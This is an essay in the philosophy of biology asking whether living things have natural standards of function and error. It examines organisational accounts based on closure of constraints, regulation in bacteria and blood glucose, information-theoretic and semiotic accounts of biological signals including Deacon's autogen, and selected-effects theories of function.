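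We still need to know when a broken regulator has failed and when it has merely changed. Suppose a mutant bacterium that has lost its repressor is in a flask where the only food is glycerol. Without glucose, CAP is on the DNA, so the mutant makes a great deal of protein that it can't use. It grows more slowly than normal cells, and we would naturally say that its regulation has failed. But in a flask where lactose is always the only food, normal cells also make the lactose proteins all the time, so the mutant loses nothing.

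The molecular damage is the same in both flasks. If failing means harming the cell now, the mutant's regulation has failed in the first flask but not in the second. If it has failed in both, the standard for failure must be something other than present harm, perhaps what repressors did for the cell's ancestors. The argument from breakdown does not determine which answer is right.

The mutant's difference from normal cells is not enough to show that it is defective. Etxeberria (2018) regards the contrast between a part's normal state and its "broken" version as the strongest basis so far for a natural standard in medicine, but she adds that living things are complex enough to be healthy in more than one way. A cell that differs from most others may therefore still be healthy.

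An infected cell raises a further difficulty. On Jost's account, a virus controls the cell's metabolism and uses it to make more viruses. This is a breakdown of regulation relative to the cell but successful control relative to the virus. The causal facts are the same either way, so they cannot settle which standard applies to the molecules involved.

The 2016 definition also has trouble with the malfunction test, as Cummins's did. A broken repressor fails conditions 4 and 5, so if we apply the conditions to each molecule separately, it is no longer a regulator. To avoid this, we have to say that it still belongs to a kind of thing whose job is to switch. Bolton and Šustar accept that regulators have functions, but the fact that a repressor can break does not explain how it came to have a function.

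However, the repressor differs from the ice dam in an important way. The cell makes its own repressors, which help keep it alive, whereas the lake does nothing to build or repair the dam it could not exist without.

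## Self-maintenance as the source of an organism's standards

A body builds and feeds its own heart, much as a cell makes its own repressors, and the heart helps keep the body alive. Supporters of the organisational account think that functions and goals come from this mutual dependence. On their view, the heart has its function because of what it now contributes to the body's self-maintenance.

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1790 described a living thing as both cause and effect of itself. Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard brought it into the modern debate in 2002 by arguing that the organisation of a self-maintaining system can ground norms for its parts. They objected that if a heart's function rested only on its ancestors' history, we would learn nothing from that function about what the heart does for the body it is in. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational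 Account of Biological Functions*, credit them with the central idea and make it more precise.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, give constraints, such as enzymes, an exact definition. Suppose that a process turns A into B. A structure C is a constraint on this process, at a time scale τ, if and only if:

1. the process goes differently with C than without it, as far as B is concerned, and
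2. the features of C that make this difference stay the same over the time τ, while the process runs.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They channel oxygen close to every cell, when it would otherwise spread only by diffusion, and they keep their shape while blood circulates. Over longer periods the body grows new vessels, so they count as constraints only at the shorter time scale.

The constraint in the heart is its architecture, including its chambers, fibres and electrical pathways, which directs energy into moving blood and is much the same after a beat as before. The heart looks like an exception because it seems to give some of its own energy to the blood, but Montévil and Mossio reply that this energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart muscle, which each beat consumes.

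Constraints eventually wear out, so something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on a second if the second constrains a process that produces features the first needs to do its work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins. The dependence is direct if the second constraint acts on the last step in producing those features.

A set of constraints has closure if:

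1. each member depends directly on at least one other member,
2. each member has at least one other member that depends on it, and
3. the set does not divide into two separate closed sets.

A much simplified cell with three constraints shows how this works. The times are only rough.

| Constraint | What it does | Time scale | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Keeps the ingredients of ribosomes together | An hour | The enzyme |
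| Ribosomes | Build copies of the enzyme | Seconds | The membrane |
| Enzyme | Carries out the last step in making the membrane | Thousandths of a second | The ribosomes |

Each of the three constraints depends on one of the others and supports the other. Removing any one breaks the circle, so the set contains no smaller closed set.

Now suppose the cell lives in a crack in a rock, which stops the current from washing the cell away, and leaves a layer of slime that slows the water flowing past. The crack is outside the closed set because the cell did not make it, and the slime is outside because nothing in the cell depends on it. Closure therefore also gives a way to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings.

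The enzyme works far faster than the membrane wears out, and it can maintain the membrane only by repeating the same reaction many times. Montévil and Mossio point out that every closed set needs at least one link like this, in which a fast process sustains a slower one, and at least one in which a slow process sustains a faster one. The time scales cannot get longer at every link in a loop and still return to their starting value.

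A closed system in this sense still needs food and energy from outside. Not every cycle has closure. In the water cycle, water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and returns in rivers. Each stage turns into the next, and none acts on another while staying the same itself. The ground and the sun constrain the cycle from outside. So the heart belongs to a closed set of constraints and the river does not, which is at least a difference in nature between them.

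### Whether a whole can cause its parts

*What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* (Cuciniello, 2026) discusses the philosopher Thomas Teufel's objection to the idea that something can be both cause and effect of itself. At any moment a whole consists of its parts, so it cannot also cause them at that moment. It can cause its later parts, as this morning's body makes some of this evening's blood cells. But if a whole is just its parts, the evening's body is a different whole, so one thing has caused another, which Teufel says looks like ordinary mechanism.

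James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne make a related objection to the claim that whole organisms control what happens inside them. When biologists look for what controls a daily rhythm or an escape from a predator, they find particular parts, such as genes or neurons.

Cuciniello replies that the organisational account does not need a whole that acts on its parts from above. "The whole" is the network of relations among the constraints, and these relations can stay the same while the cell replaces its matter. In the simplified cell, no single enzyme molecule lasts long, but there is always an enzyme that maintains the membrane. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) similarly hold that closure need not involve causation between levels.

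This seems to answer DiFrisco and Gawne, who concede that the organisational account may be defensible. It also answers Teufel, if the relations stay the same. An organism that reorganises itself as it grows is a harder case.

### Three conditions for a function

According to Mossio and colleagues, a type of trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation,
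2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait, and
3. the system is differentiated, meaning that it makes several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart has a function because it circulates the blood, the body builds and feeds the heart, and the body also makes other organs, such as lungs and kidneys. Oxygen is just as necessary but has no function, because the body does not make the oxygen it breathes.

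Mossio and colleagues derive norms from the same circular dependence. A self-maintaining system's existence depends partly on its own activity, so it must behave in certain ways or cease to exist. They conclude that the norms of its activity are its own conditions of existence, which no designer or observer has to supply.

However, this "must" is conditional. A snowman must stay below freezing to go on existing, but nobody thinks a melting snowman is doing badly at something. An organism differs from a snowman because it helps to create the conditions it needs. A candle flame does this too, because its heat vaporises the wax, keeps the gas hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air.

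Convection cells are another example. Heating a thin layer of liquid strongly enough from below makes its molecules circulate in hexagonal cells, each turning in the opposite direction to its neighbours. The molecules create this pattern, which then determines which way each of them turns.

In 2009, Mossio and colleagues used a looser notion of closure, on which it is enough that a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes beneath it sustain each other. Flames and convection cells have closure in this sense. They lack functions, because everything in a flame contributes to the same single pattern. But Mossio and colleagues said that closure alone grounds goals and norms, which implies that a flame has both. That is hard to accept. If a draught blows out a candle, we don't think that the flame has fallen short of a standard. (Luca Corti doubts that the account yields genuine norms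 even for organisms.)

The account does better on the accident test, although it ranks some accidental effects below primary functions instead of excluding them. Mossio and colleagues accept that making sounds and holding up spectacles can be "secondary" functions of the heart and the nose, since both effects can help people stay alive. A part's primary function, such as pumping blood or warming air, is what the part contributes to the most basic form of self-maintenance that would produce it.

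On this account, the mutant bacterium's loss of its repressor is a failure in the glycerol flask, because a repressor would help the cell maintain itself by stopping it from making useless protein. The loss is not a failure in the flask where lactose is always the only food, since a repressor would contribute nothing there.

The malfunction test is harder to pass. A stopped heart no longer helps maintain the body, so on its own it does not meet the first condition for having a function. Mossio and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning functions to types of trait within a class of systems, such as hearts in humans. Members of a class can often stay alive in more than one way. Every way of living as a human requires blood circulation, but a blind person finds food and gets around without sight. That person's eyes are dysfunctional relative to the ways of living that rely on sight.

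This keeps the ordinary verdict, but the standard no longer comes only from the individual's self-maintenance. Someone blind from birth may maintain themselves well, but we call their eyes defective because we compare them with other people's eyes. As with Conley's proposal, we can ask why other people should set the standard.

### Parts that do not maintain their bearer

The sex organs of Cummins's salmon do nothing to maintain the fish. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive organs have no function relative to the individual. They suggest that these organs have a function in a larger self-maintaining system that includes the individual, such as a lineage in which each generation produces the next. They admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of these systems. Craig Delancey prefers separate accounts of functions within a generation and across generations.

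Programmed cell death raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Animal cells make enzymes that, once active, take the cell apart instead of maintaining it. Here the larger system is easy to find, because it is the whole organism. In a human embryo, for example, the cells between the developing fingers die and the fingers separate. Cuciniello cites Philippe Huneman's point that we can understand which cells die in a forming organ only by treating the whole organism as the norm.

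Bacteria are a harder case for the organisational account. Some kill themselves when a virus infects them, before it can multiply, and this protects the bacteria nearby. These cells are not part of a larger body that their death could help maintain, so on this account their death has a function only if the population or the lineage counts as the self-maintaining system.

### From having a goal to pursuing one

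Bich, who helped develop the organisational account, argued in 2024 that closure is not enough to explain goals. He thinks the concept is too permissive, because it might apply to convection cells and ecosystems, and that it fails to describe how an organism changes what it does to stay alive.

The stricter 2015 definition already seems to exclude convection cells and flames, because it requires each constraint to depend on another, and a flame has only one constraint. But Mossio and Bich, who support the account, still called the case of self-organising physical systems controversial in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017). They also allowed that ecosystems might have closure and therefore goals.

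Bich's solution is to require regulatory control as well as closure. Some of the system's constraints must adjust the others to suit conditions, as a kinase does. This rules out a convection cell, which has only one constraint and so has no other to adjust it. Ecosystems have many parts with different roles, and some philosophers argue that they have closure. Nobody has shown that they have regulatory control, but Bich leaves open whether an ecosystem could have it.

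The objection that closure is too thin seems more serious. On the basic account, a system either maintains itself or it doesn't, so nothing an organism does can count as a mistake until the organism dies. But cells constantly adjust their activity. For example, they break down glucose when they are short of energy, and they divide only at certain moments. A cell that divides at the wrong moment has made a mistake even if it survives, and may still be able to correct it.

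Bich therefore distinguishes having a goal from pursuing one. A system has a goal if its own activity produces the conditions for its existence. It pursues the goal if it also adjusts its activity to circumstances to maintain those conditions. This adds a step to Jonas's distinction between serving a purpose and having one. The chemoton, whose three cycles simply run on whatever materials they get, would have a goal without pursuing it. Bich thinks that actual organisms always do both, because no cell could survive with all its reactions running unchecked.

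Bich often says that regulators "evaluate" conditions and that cells "make decisions". We can take this to mean only that their activity depends on conditions in a way that helps the cell. Javier González de Prado and Cristian Saborido argue that regulation by itself is enough for a purpose, because a regulator selects among the possible states of what it regulates. Bich holds instead that regulation gives rise to goals only within a system that maintains itself.

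### The example of blood glucose

Bich proposes to analyse purposeful activity by asking about five things. We can apply his analysis to what happens after a meal:

1. **The conditions.** The level of glucose in the blood rises, perhaps from 5 to 7 millimoles per litre.
2. **The actions.** Muscle and fat take up more glucose, and the liver stores glucose instead of releasing it.
3. **The regulators.** Beta cells in the pancreas take in some of the glucose and respond by releasing the hormone insulin.
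4. **Their effect on other constraints.** Insulin causes muscle and fat cells to move more glucose transporters to their surfaces. In the liver, it sets off reactions that turn off glycogen phosphorylase and turn on the enzyme that builds glycogen.
5. **The contribution to self-maintenance.** The body avoids the damage that persistently high glucose does to blood vessels and nerves, and has a store to feed the brain between meals.

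When glucose falls too low, other cells in the pancreas release a different hormone, glucagon, and the liver releases glucose again.

The analysis can locate a failure. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system has destroyed the beta cells, so the regulator is missing. In type 2 diabetes, the tissues respond too weakly to insulin, so the regulator has too little effect on the other constraints. The beta cells often fail later as well.

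The analysis also helps with the problem of the fever and the brain injury, where two control loops had the same reference value but only one setting was right. Blood glucose can rise during hard exercise because adrenaline makes the liver release glucose, which the muscles then burn. The same level in a diabetic at rest is a fault, because it doesn't contribute to the body's maintenance in the same way. So the standard still comes from self-maintenance, as it did before Bich added regulation. Regulation adds a way for an organism to do better or worse by that standard while it is still alive.

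Ezequiel Di Paolo had made a similar argument in 2005. He held that self-production is all or nothing, so it cannot explain why one state of a living organism is better than another. He proposed that an organism also needs adaptivity, the capacity to register whether it is approaching the limits of its viability and to turn back before it reaches them. Suppose two people have the same rather low glucose level, but it is rising in one and falling in the other. They are equally far from danger, but only the second is heading towards it, and an adaptive body would treat the two cases differently. Ashby's essential variables also had limits, but Di Paolo requires the organism to be sensitive to where it stands in relation to them.

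Organisms usually sense how close they are to the limits of viability indirectly, and they can get it wrong. The body adjusts breathing mainly by sensing carbon dioxide and the oxygen dissolved in the blood. Carbon monoxide replaces oxygen in the red blood cells but leaves both measurements nearly normal, so a person can be dying from lack of oxygen without feeling short of breath. If the limits of viability set the standard, we can call the body's response wrong even though no part of the control loop has broken.

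### When the self changes

Cuciniello argues that the two versions of the organisational account have opposite strengths. The minimal version, based on closure, is compatible with ordinary physical causes because it needs only a network of constraints whose relations stay the same. But it is narrow, suited to the physiology of an organism that already exists, where changes serve to preserve the existing organisation, as when one kidney grows larger to make up for the loss of the other. The version that makes regulation central can describe more of what organisms do but has trouble with development.

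A tadpole that turns into a frog dismantles its gills and tail and builds lungs and legs. If its goal is to maintain its own organisation, it seems to do so by destroying that organisation. Bich and Derek Skillings reply that development has no intermediate stages, so the tadpole is not an unfinished frog. The animal maintains itself throughout, while its regulators control the change from one organisation to the next.

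Critics have objected to this reply on two grounds. Laura Nuño de la Rosa points out that a very early vertebrate embryo does not maintain itself as a whole. The fertilised egg is a single integrated cell, but after it first divides, the resulting cells are mostly maintained by processes within each cell, and the embryo can still split into twins. Bich and Skillings answer that development begins only once the cells have formed one integrated organism, not with the egg. This answer is consistent, but it excludes much of what biologists study as development.

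Tiago Rama objects that what a tadpole needs to stay alive today does not explain why it becomes a frog. DiFrisco and Mossio propose that an organism remains the same individual through such changes if a continuous causal process links each organisation to the next. That may explain why the frog is the same animal as the tadpole, but not why becoming a frog was the right change.

Without thyroid hormone, a tadpole cannot turn into a frog, but it can survive and grow into a giant tadpole. The axolotl, a salamander, normally keeps its gills and breeds without ever leaving the water. Both animals maintain themselves, and in both a continuous process links each stage to the next. Yet we would say that the giant tadpole's development has failed and the axolotl's has not. We need a standard beyond the animal's own survival to make that judgment, even if our reason is that the giant tadpole may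 be unable to breed.

Cuciniello thinks that the goals of development may really come from evolution, in which case regulation "establishes goals *on behalf of* natural selection" and it is unclear whether those goals are intrinsic to the organism. Cuciniello tentatively suggests treating the lineage as a larger organised system, whose members help to shape their own evolution. Mossio and colleagues offered the same solution for the salmon. But on Bich's revised account a system with goals must have regulators, and nobody has identified any that belong to a lineage rather than to the organisms in it. If lineages have none, the revision that excludes ecosystems also excludes lineages, which were the basis for attributing a function to the salmon's sex organs.

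## Information and signs in living systems

A regulator can adjust a cell to its conditions only if something in the cell varies with those conditions. The shape of the lac repressor varies with lactose, and the activity of beta cells varies with glucose. Biologists say such parts carry information, and information can apparently be wrong. In carbon monoxide poisoning, the body lacks oxygen but breathes as if it had enough. Bolton and Šustar preferred to argue from regulation, but if a state inside an organism can be false, truth might be a natural standard of its own.

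### What mutual information leaves out

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to solve the engineering problem of transmitting messages accurately, and he deliberately set aside what the messages mean. Mutual information, one of the theory's basic quantities, measures how much knowing the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state of another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.

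For two things X and Y, with possible states x and y, the formula is:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability of finding the two states together, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if X and Y were unrelated. The sum runs over every pair of states.

Suppose that food is near a cell half the time, and that a signal inside the cell is wrong on 10 per cent of occasions, whether or not there is food. The probabilities are then:

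| | Food | No food |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Signal off | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the signal had nothing to do with food, each entry would be 0.25. The two matching pairs together contribute 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.76, and the two mismatched pairs together contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about −0.23. So the signal carries about 0.53 bits of information about food.

If the signal is reversed, so that it is usually off when there is food and on when there is none, the formula still gives 0.53 bits. A signal that was always "wrong" would carry a full bit, as would one that was always right. Nothing in the formula makes "on" stand for food. We could call a tenth of the signals errors only because we had already decided what they stood for. Mutual information falls as a signal becomes less reliable, but an unreliable signal is not the same as a false one. The measure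 is also symmetrical, so the food carries 0.53 bits about the signal, though nobody thinks that food represents the state of a cell.

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon (2008), in *Shannon-Boltzmann-Darwin*, gives the example of a typing error, which removes some information about what the writer meant but gives a prospective employer information about the typist. Whether the error is signal or noise depends on what the reader wants to know.

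### How a bacterium climbs towards food

*Escherichia coli* swims towards certain chemicals, a behaviour known as chemotaxis. It cannot steer. It swims in fairly straight runs, and between runs it tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. It makes progress by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. The steps are as follows:

1. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
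2. The binding makes CheA, a kinase attached to the receptors, less active.
3. CheA normally attaches phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, while another protein, CheZ, removes them. With CheA less active, fewer copies of CheY have a phosphate.
4. CheY with a phosphate binds to the motors that drive the cell and makes them reverse, which causes a tumble. With less of it, the cell keeps running.

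These steps alone would make the cell respond to how much attractant there is. To climb, it must detect whether the amount is rising, and a slower process called adaptation makes this possible. One enzyme steadily attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active. A second enzyme removes the tags, and works faster when CheA has given it a phosphate. When attractant makes CheA less active, the second enzyme slows down, methyl groups build up, and CheA returns to its usual activity even though the attractant is still there. The methyl groups therefore act as a memory of recent attractant levels, and the cell responds to the difference between those levels and the current one. This is integral control, with the methyl groups in place of the thermostat's accumulated increases in heating.

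Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (*E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, 2021) measured how much information passes through this system. They held cells still, raised and lowered the attractant by 10 per cent, and followed CheA's activity through fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ. The typical cell adapted in about 10 seconds. They combined these results with tracks of freely swimming cells.

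Mattingly and colleagues used transfer entropy to measure the information passing from a signal to a swimming cell. Transfer entropy counts only what the signal adds to a prediction of the cell's next state when the cell's past is already known. Mutual information was the wrong measure because the cell's own movement causes the changes it senses, so its movements correlate with those changes even if it does not respond to them.

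In gentle gradients the cells received only about 0.01 bits per second. A run lasts about a second, and a cell would need about one bit per run to know whether it was heading up or down, so it gets roughly a hundredth of the information it would need. But the greatest possible climbing speed rises with the square root of the information rate, so even a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 per cent of swimming speed. The cells climbed at about 66 per cent of the maximum speed possible with the information they had.

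Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, found that in shallow gradients the bacteria encode only about a hundredth of the information contained in the arrival of molecules at their receptors. In steeper gradients they encode about a tenth. Most of the noise comes from inside the cell, although biophysicists had long thought that bacteria sense about as well as physics permits and are limited by the randomness of those arrivals.

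The attractant in the 2021 experiments was methyl-aspartate, a relative of aspartate that *E. coli* cannot use as food. The cells climbed its gradient efficiently, although this would not have led them to food. The measurements give no reason to call this a mistake. They show that CheA's activity follows changes in methyl-aspartate. Even the 66 per cent figure measures how well the cells climb, which Mattingly and colleagues took to be the goal of chemotaxis.

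### Information that survival depends on

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, tried to supply what Shannon left out. They call ordinary correlation syntactic information. Semantic information is the part of it that a system needs in order to go on existing. Their method for finding it is roughly this:

1. Choose a system, its surroundings and a period of time. Choose also a viability function, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of that period.
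2. Scramble some of the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leave everything else as it was, and see how much viability the system loses.
3. Try different ways of scrambling, and find the one that destroys the most information without changing viability.
4. The information that remains is the semantic information.

Some birds hide food and remember where it is. If we moved these birds to random parts of the forest, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die. If we swapped rocks between fields, they would not crumble any sooner, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean would last about as long as before. So the birds depend on information and the rocks and the hurricane do not, although the hurricane, like the birds, needs a constant supply of energy.

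Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a case where food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. An agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat it from one place away. This knowledge is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But if the food is in any of the three middle places, the agent can eat it immediately, so it gains nothing by distinguishing between them. Grouping those three together leaves three possibilities, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Knowing which one is true takes 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information, while the other 0.95 bits are correct but don't help the agent get food.

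Later simulations found the same pattern. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) simulated a forager that heads for any food within a distance R and collects it within a smaller distance r. They added noise to its sense of direction and measured how long it lived. Its life expectancy barely changed until the noise passed a threshold, then fell sharply. The threshold depends only on r and R. When R is twice r, the forager's aim can be off by up to 30 degrees either way before it starts to miss. It therefore needs only log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information about direction each time it detects food, and more would barely extend its life.

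Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, applied the measure to a simulated bacterium that runs and tumbles on a grid. The bacterium could at first count up to nine nutrients around it, and the researchers lowered this limit step by step. A limit of three was enough for nearly full survival when nutrients were scarce. When nutrients were more plentiful, the bacterium needed a limit of four, because a cell that counts only to three cannot tell a good place from a better one.

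This is progress because the measure separates correlations that matter to a system from those that do not. It handles error less well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their account allows for mistakes because information can have negative value. They imagine a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food, swims away from it, and would live longer if we scrambled what it sensed. But this mutant senses the direction correctly and responds to it wrongly. The value of information is also an average over a range of cases. If a generally useful signal comes on once when there is no food, its value stays positive, and the measure does not identify that false alarm as an error.

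The measure also depends on the viability function. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) said that the scientist studying the system chooses this function. They thought this less arbitrary than assigning the system a goal, since any physical thing can last or fail to last, and almost any goal requires lasting. In *The Physics of Life* (2025), Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, go further and say that viability emerges from how a system and its surroundings behave, rather than being imposed from outside. For instance, it may depend on whether the system avoids a death-like state that it cannot leave.

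A system's behaviour can show which states it never comes back from but, as with the melting snowman, not that entering them is a failure. By this measure, a rock has almost no semantic information because scrambling makes no difference to it, but the rock's persistence still counts as viability in the same way as the bacterium's.

Once someone has chosen a viability function, the measure gives a result for many things we would hesitate to call organisms. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies it to a model planet on which life and climate affect each other. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) widens the definition to cover information a system needs to achieve its goal, which in this case is supplied by engineers.

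For organisms, the choice of viability function can change whether information counts as useful. The scent of the home stream guides Cummins's salmon to the place where they spawn and die, so on a measure of individual viability that information is useless or harmful. Bartlett and colleagues describe a related measure that uses population growth instead. In the simplest case, where only organisms suited to the present environment reproduce, a cue that carries 0.53 bits can multiply growth by up to 2^0.53, or about 1.4, in each generation. This measure suits the salmon better, but it judges information by its effect on the population rather than the individual.

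### Signs, codes and records

Biosemiotics starts from the idea of a sign. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that a sign involves three things: the sign itself, the object it stands for, and an effect on whatever interprets it, which he called the interpretant. *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* gives the example of smoke as a sign of fire, where the interpretant is the idea that smoke usually indicates fire.

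The Danish biochemist Jesper Hoffmeyer applied Peirce's scheme to living things, down to single cells, which he could do because an interpretant does not have to be a thought. In an example from *The Semiosis of “Side Effects” in Genetic Interventions*, *E. coli* takes an artificial sweetener to stand for food, and the interpretant is the bacterium's movement towards it. The interpretant seems to make room for error, since the cell behaves as it would towards food when there is none. But this assumes that the object is food. If the object is anything that fits the receptor, the cell is right about the sweetener. Peirce's scheme requires a sign to have an object but gives no way to find out which object a bacterium's sign has.

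Marcello Barbieri, an Italian embryologist, thought that cells have codes and meaning but no interpreters. He used "code" to mean a set of rules connecting two kinds of molecule that chemistry alone does not pair up. Adaptor molecules make the connection, and in the genetic code these are transfer RNAs. One part of a transfer RNA recognises a codon, a group of three bases, and another part carries an amino acid. The pairing of codons with amino acids is arbitrary in the way that Monod thought the pairing of signals with genes was.

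Barbieri's idea is precise enough for a computer to search for codes. *Molecular Codes in Biological and Chemical Reaction Networks* describes such a search, which needed no interpreter and covered gene translation and cell signalling as well as combustion and the chemistry of the Martian atmosphere. In the signalling networks, the search identified high concentrations of kinases as signs and the concentrations of their target molecules as meanings.

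Error is harder to account for. In most organisms the codon CUG stands for the amino acid leucine, but in the yeast *Candida albicans* it usually stands for serine. Inserting serine was presumably once a mistake among the yeast's ancestors, and now it is the rule. A complete list of which codon went with which amino acid, and how often, would not show when the mistake became the rule.

The physicist Howard Pattee asked in 1969 how a molecule becomes a message. He pointed out that DNA is about equally stable whatever the order of its bases, so energy does not determine the order, just as the chemistry of ink does not determine what someone writes. The order can therefore stay the same for a long time while it controls fast reactions. This makes DNA suitable for keeping records, but it becomes a record only in a cell that has the machinery to read it, and the cell builds that machinery by reading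 the DNA. Pattee called this circle semantic closure.

### Deacon's autogen

Deacon begins with the interpreter. He asks what is the simplest thing that could treat a molecule as a sign, and his answer is the autogen, a hypothetical chemical system that needs no genes. It works like this:

1. Two catalysts each help to make the other out of smaller molecules, the substrates, in the surrounding water. Left alone, they would use up the substrates nearby and drift apart.
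2. Their reactions also make a by-product whose molecules join up into a closed shell, as the proteins in the coat of a virus do. The shell is most likely to form where the by-product is most concentrated, which is around the catalysts.
3. The shell traps the catalysts. The substrates inside run out, the reactions stop, and the autogen becomes inert.
4. If heat or a collision breaks the shell, the catalysts spill out. If there are substrates outside, the reactions start again and a new shell forms. Sometimes two form.

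Each process provides what the other needs. The catalysts supply the material for the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts together.

Deacon then adds places on the shell where substrate molecules can attach, each of which weakens it slightly. The shell now tends to break where substrates are plentiful and the autogen can re-form. The attached molecules are a sign of good conditions, and the breaking of the shell is the interpretant. In a further version, a chain-like molecule holds the catalysts in an order that favours the right reactions, and so stores part of the system's organisation. Deacon takes this to show that DNA and RNA took over work that systems like the autogen were already doing, and so were not the original source of biological information.

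The autogen model accounts for error better than the other proposals do. Suppose that molecules fit the binding sites on the shell but the catalysts can't use them. The shell breaks, there is nothing to rebuild it from, and the catalysts drift away. We can say that the attached molecules were misleading on this occasion, however reliable they usually are. We also have a reason to say that they stood for substrates, and not for anything that fits, since the autogen can re-form only if there are substrates outside.

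### The beneficiary objection

Critics object that talk of signs assumes what it should explain. A molecule is a sign only for an interpreter, and a mistake matters only to something it can harm. If we begin by describing a cell as an interpreter with interests, we have already assumed that there are natural standards.

Deacon himself states a version of the problem. The mark that a signet ring leaves in wax is only a shape until someone interprets it as standing for the ring's owner. If we explain that interpretation by further signs in the person's mind, those signs need an interpreter too. *The Informational Substrate of Chemical Evolution* applies the problem to molecules. We might describe a substrate as acting on an enzyme to help the cell, but the same reaction can take place in a test tube, where it helps nothing. Natural selection has already shaped the cell's enzyme, so the example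 cannot explain how signs arose before there was life.

Hoffmeyer argued that interpretation comes in degrees. He used the term "semiotic freedom" for the range of meanings open to a system, and thought that bacteria have very little of it and people have a great deal. This makes it less strange to call a bacterium an interpreter, but it does not explain why the simplest systems on the scale count as interpreters at all.

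Barbieri argued that cells only have to make and follow codes, and do not need an interpreter. In his view, interpretation arrived much later, with animals that have nervous systems. This avoids the regress, but his account includes nothing that depends on the code, so we cannot say why the yeast's ancestors were wrong to insert serine.

Semantic closure gives Pattee a stronger reply because the record and its reader produce each other, so no reader has to exist first. But closure explains only how a cell can contain something that reads DNA, not why it would be bad for the cell if the reading stopped.

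Deacon's reply is the best of the four because the autogen contains only ordinary chemistry and he does not assume a beneficiary. If there is one, it is the autogen itself, which persists because of how its parts are organised. Deacon follows Bickhard in holding that error depends on the organisation of a self-maintaining process, so his reply works only if self-maintenance can set a standard for the autogen but not for a candle flame. Supporters of closure think it can set one where distinct parts depend on each other.

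*Exploring Information and Communication Theories for Synthetic Cell Research* proposes the stricter requirement that a synthetic cell be able to change how it responds to a signal. Otherwise, the signal's meaning comes from the designer, as with a machine. This seems too strict, since it would also exclude much of what bacteria do. For example, *E. coli* adapts to a steady level of aspartate, but an individual cell cannot learn to swim away from aspartate instead of toward it.

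If self-maintenance sets the standard, signs explain how an organism can be wrong before it comes to harm, or without ever coming to harm. Harmless error is the awkward case. Suppose a cell climbs towards methyl-aspartate in a flask where food is plentiful everywhere. The cell loses nothing, so this is a mistake only if a mistake doesn't have to harm the cell. In that case, the receptors must be for finding food in some sense that doesn't depend on what happens in this flask. Teleosemantics is an attempt to define that sense by what receptors did for the cell's ancestors.

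## Selection history, representation and error

According to the selected-effects account, a bacterium's receptors are for finding food because similar receptors helped its ancestors find food and so reproduce. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions in the 1980s and early 1990s.

### The function of a part that does not work

Artiga and Martínez, in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, state what history-based accounts have in common. A trait T has the function of producing an effect E in an organism if and only if:

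1. T contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors, in the fairly recent past, by producing E, and
2. this helps to explain why the organism now has T.

Millikan's and Neander's versions require the explanation to involve natural selection, so animals with the trait must have left more descendants than rivals without it.

Suppose an animal is born with a malformed kidney that cannot filter its blood. Filtering is still the kidney's function, because the animal would not have kidneys if earlier kidneys had not filtered. Artiga (2011) explains in *Re-Organizing Organizational Accounts of Function* that a trait's history determines its function, while its present state determines whether it performs that function. The account therefore passes the malfunction test. It also passes the accident test, because holding up spectacles does not help explain why people have noses.

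Selection history makes several cases that troubled the organisational account easier to handle. The salmon's sex organs have a function because earlier salmon reproduced with them. The giant tadpole's development has failed because its ancestors bred as frogs, but the axolotl's has not, since its ancestors bred without leaving the water. The bacterium that has lost its repressor is defective in both flasks, including the one where the loss does no harm, because repressors kept its ancestors from making useless protein.

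That last verdict could change if the bacterium's descendants lived on lactose alone for long enough. Repressors would stop contributing to their fitness, and the clause about the recent past implies that a repressor would then have no function. Artiga and Martínez accept that it is vague how much a trait must have contributed to fitness.

The most common objection is that the account makes what a heart does now irrelevant to its function, because the function depends on what other hearts did long ago. Yet William Harvey studied what hearts do and worked out in 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's theory, that the heart circulates the blood. The best reply is that Harvey could discover the heart's function without knowing what made it a function, just as people could identify water before they knew its chemical composition.

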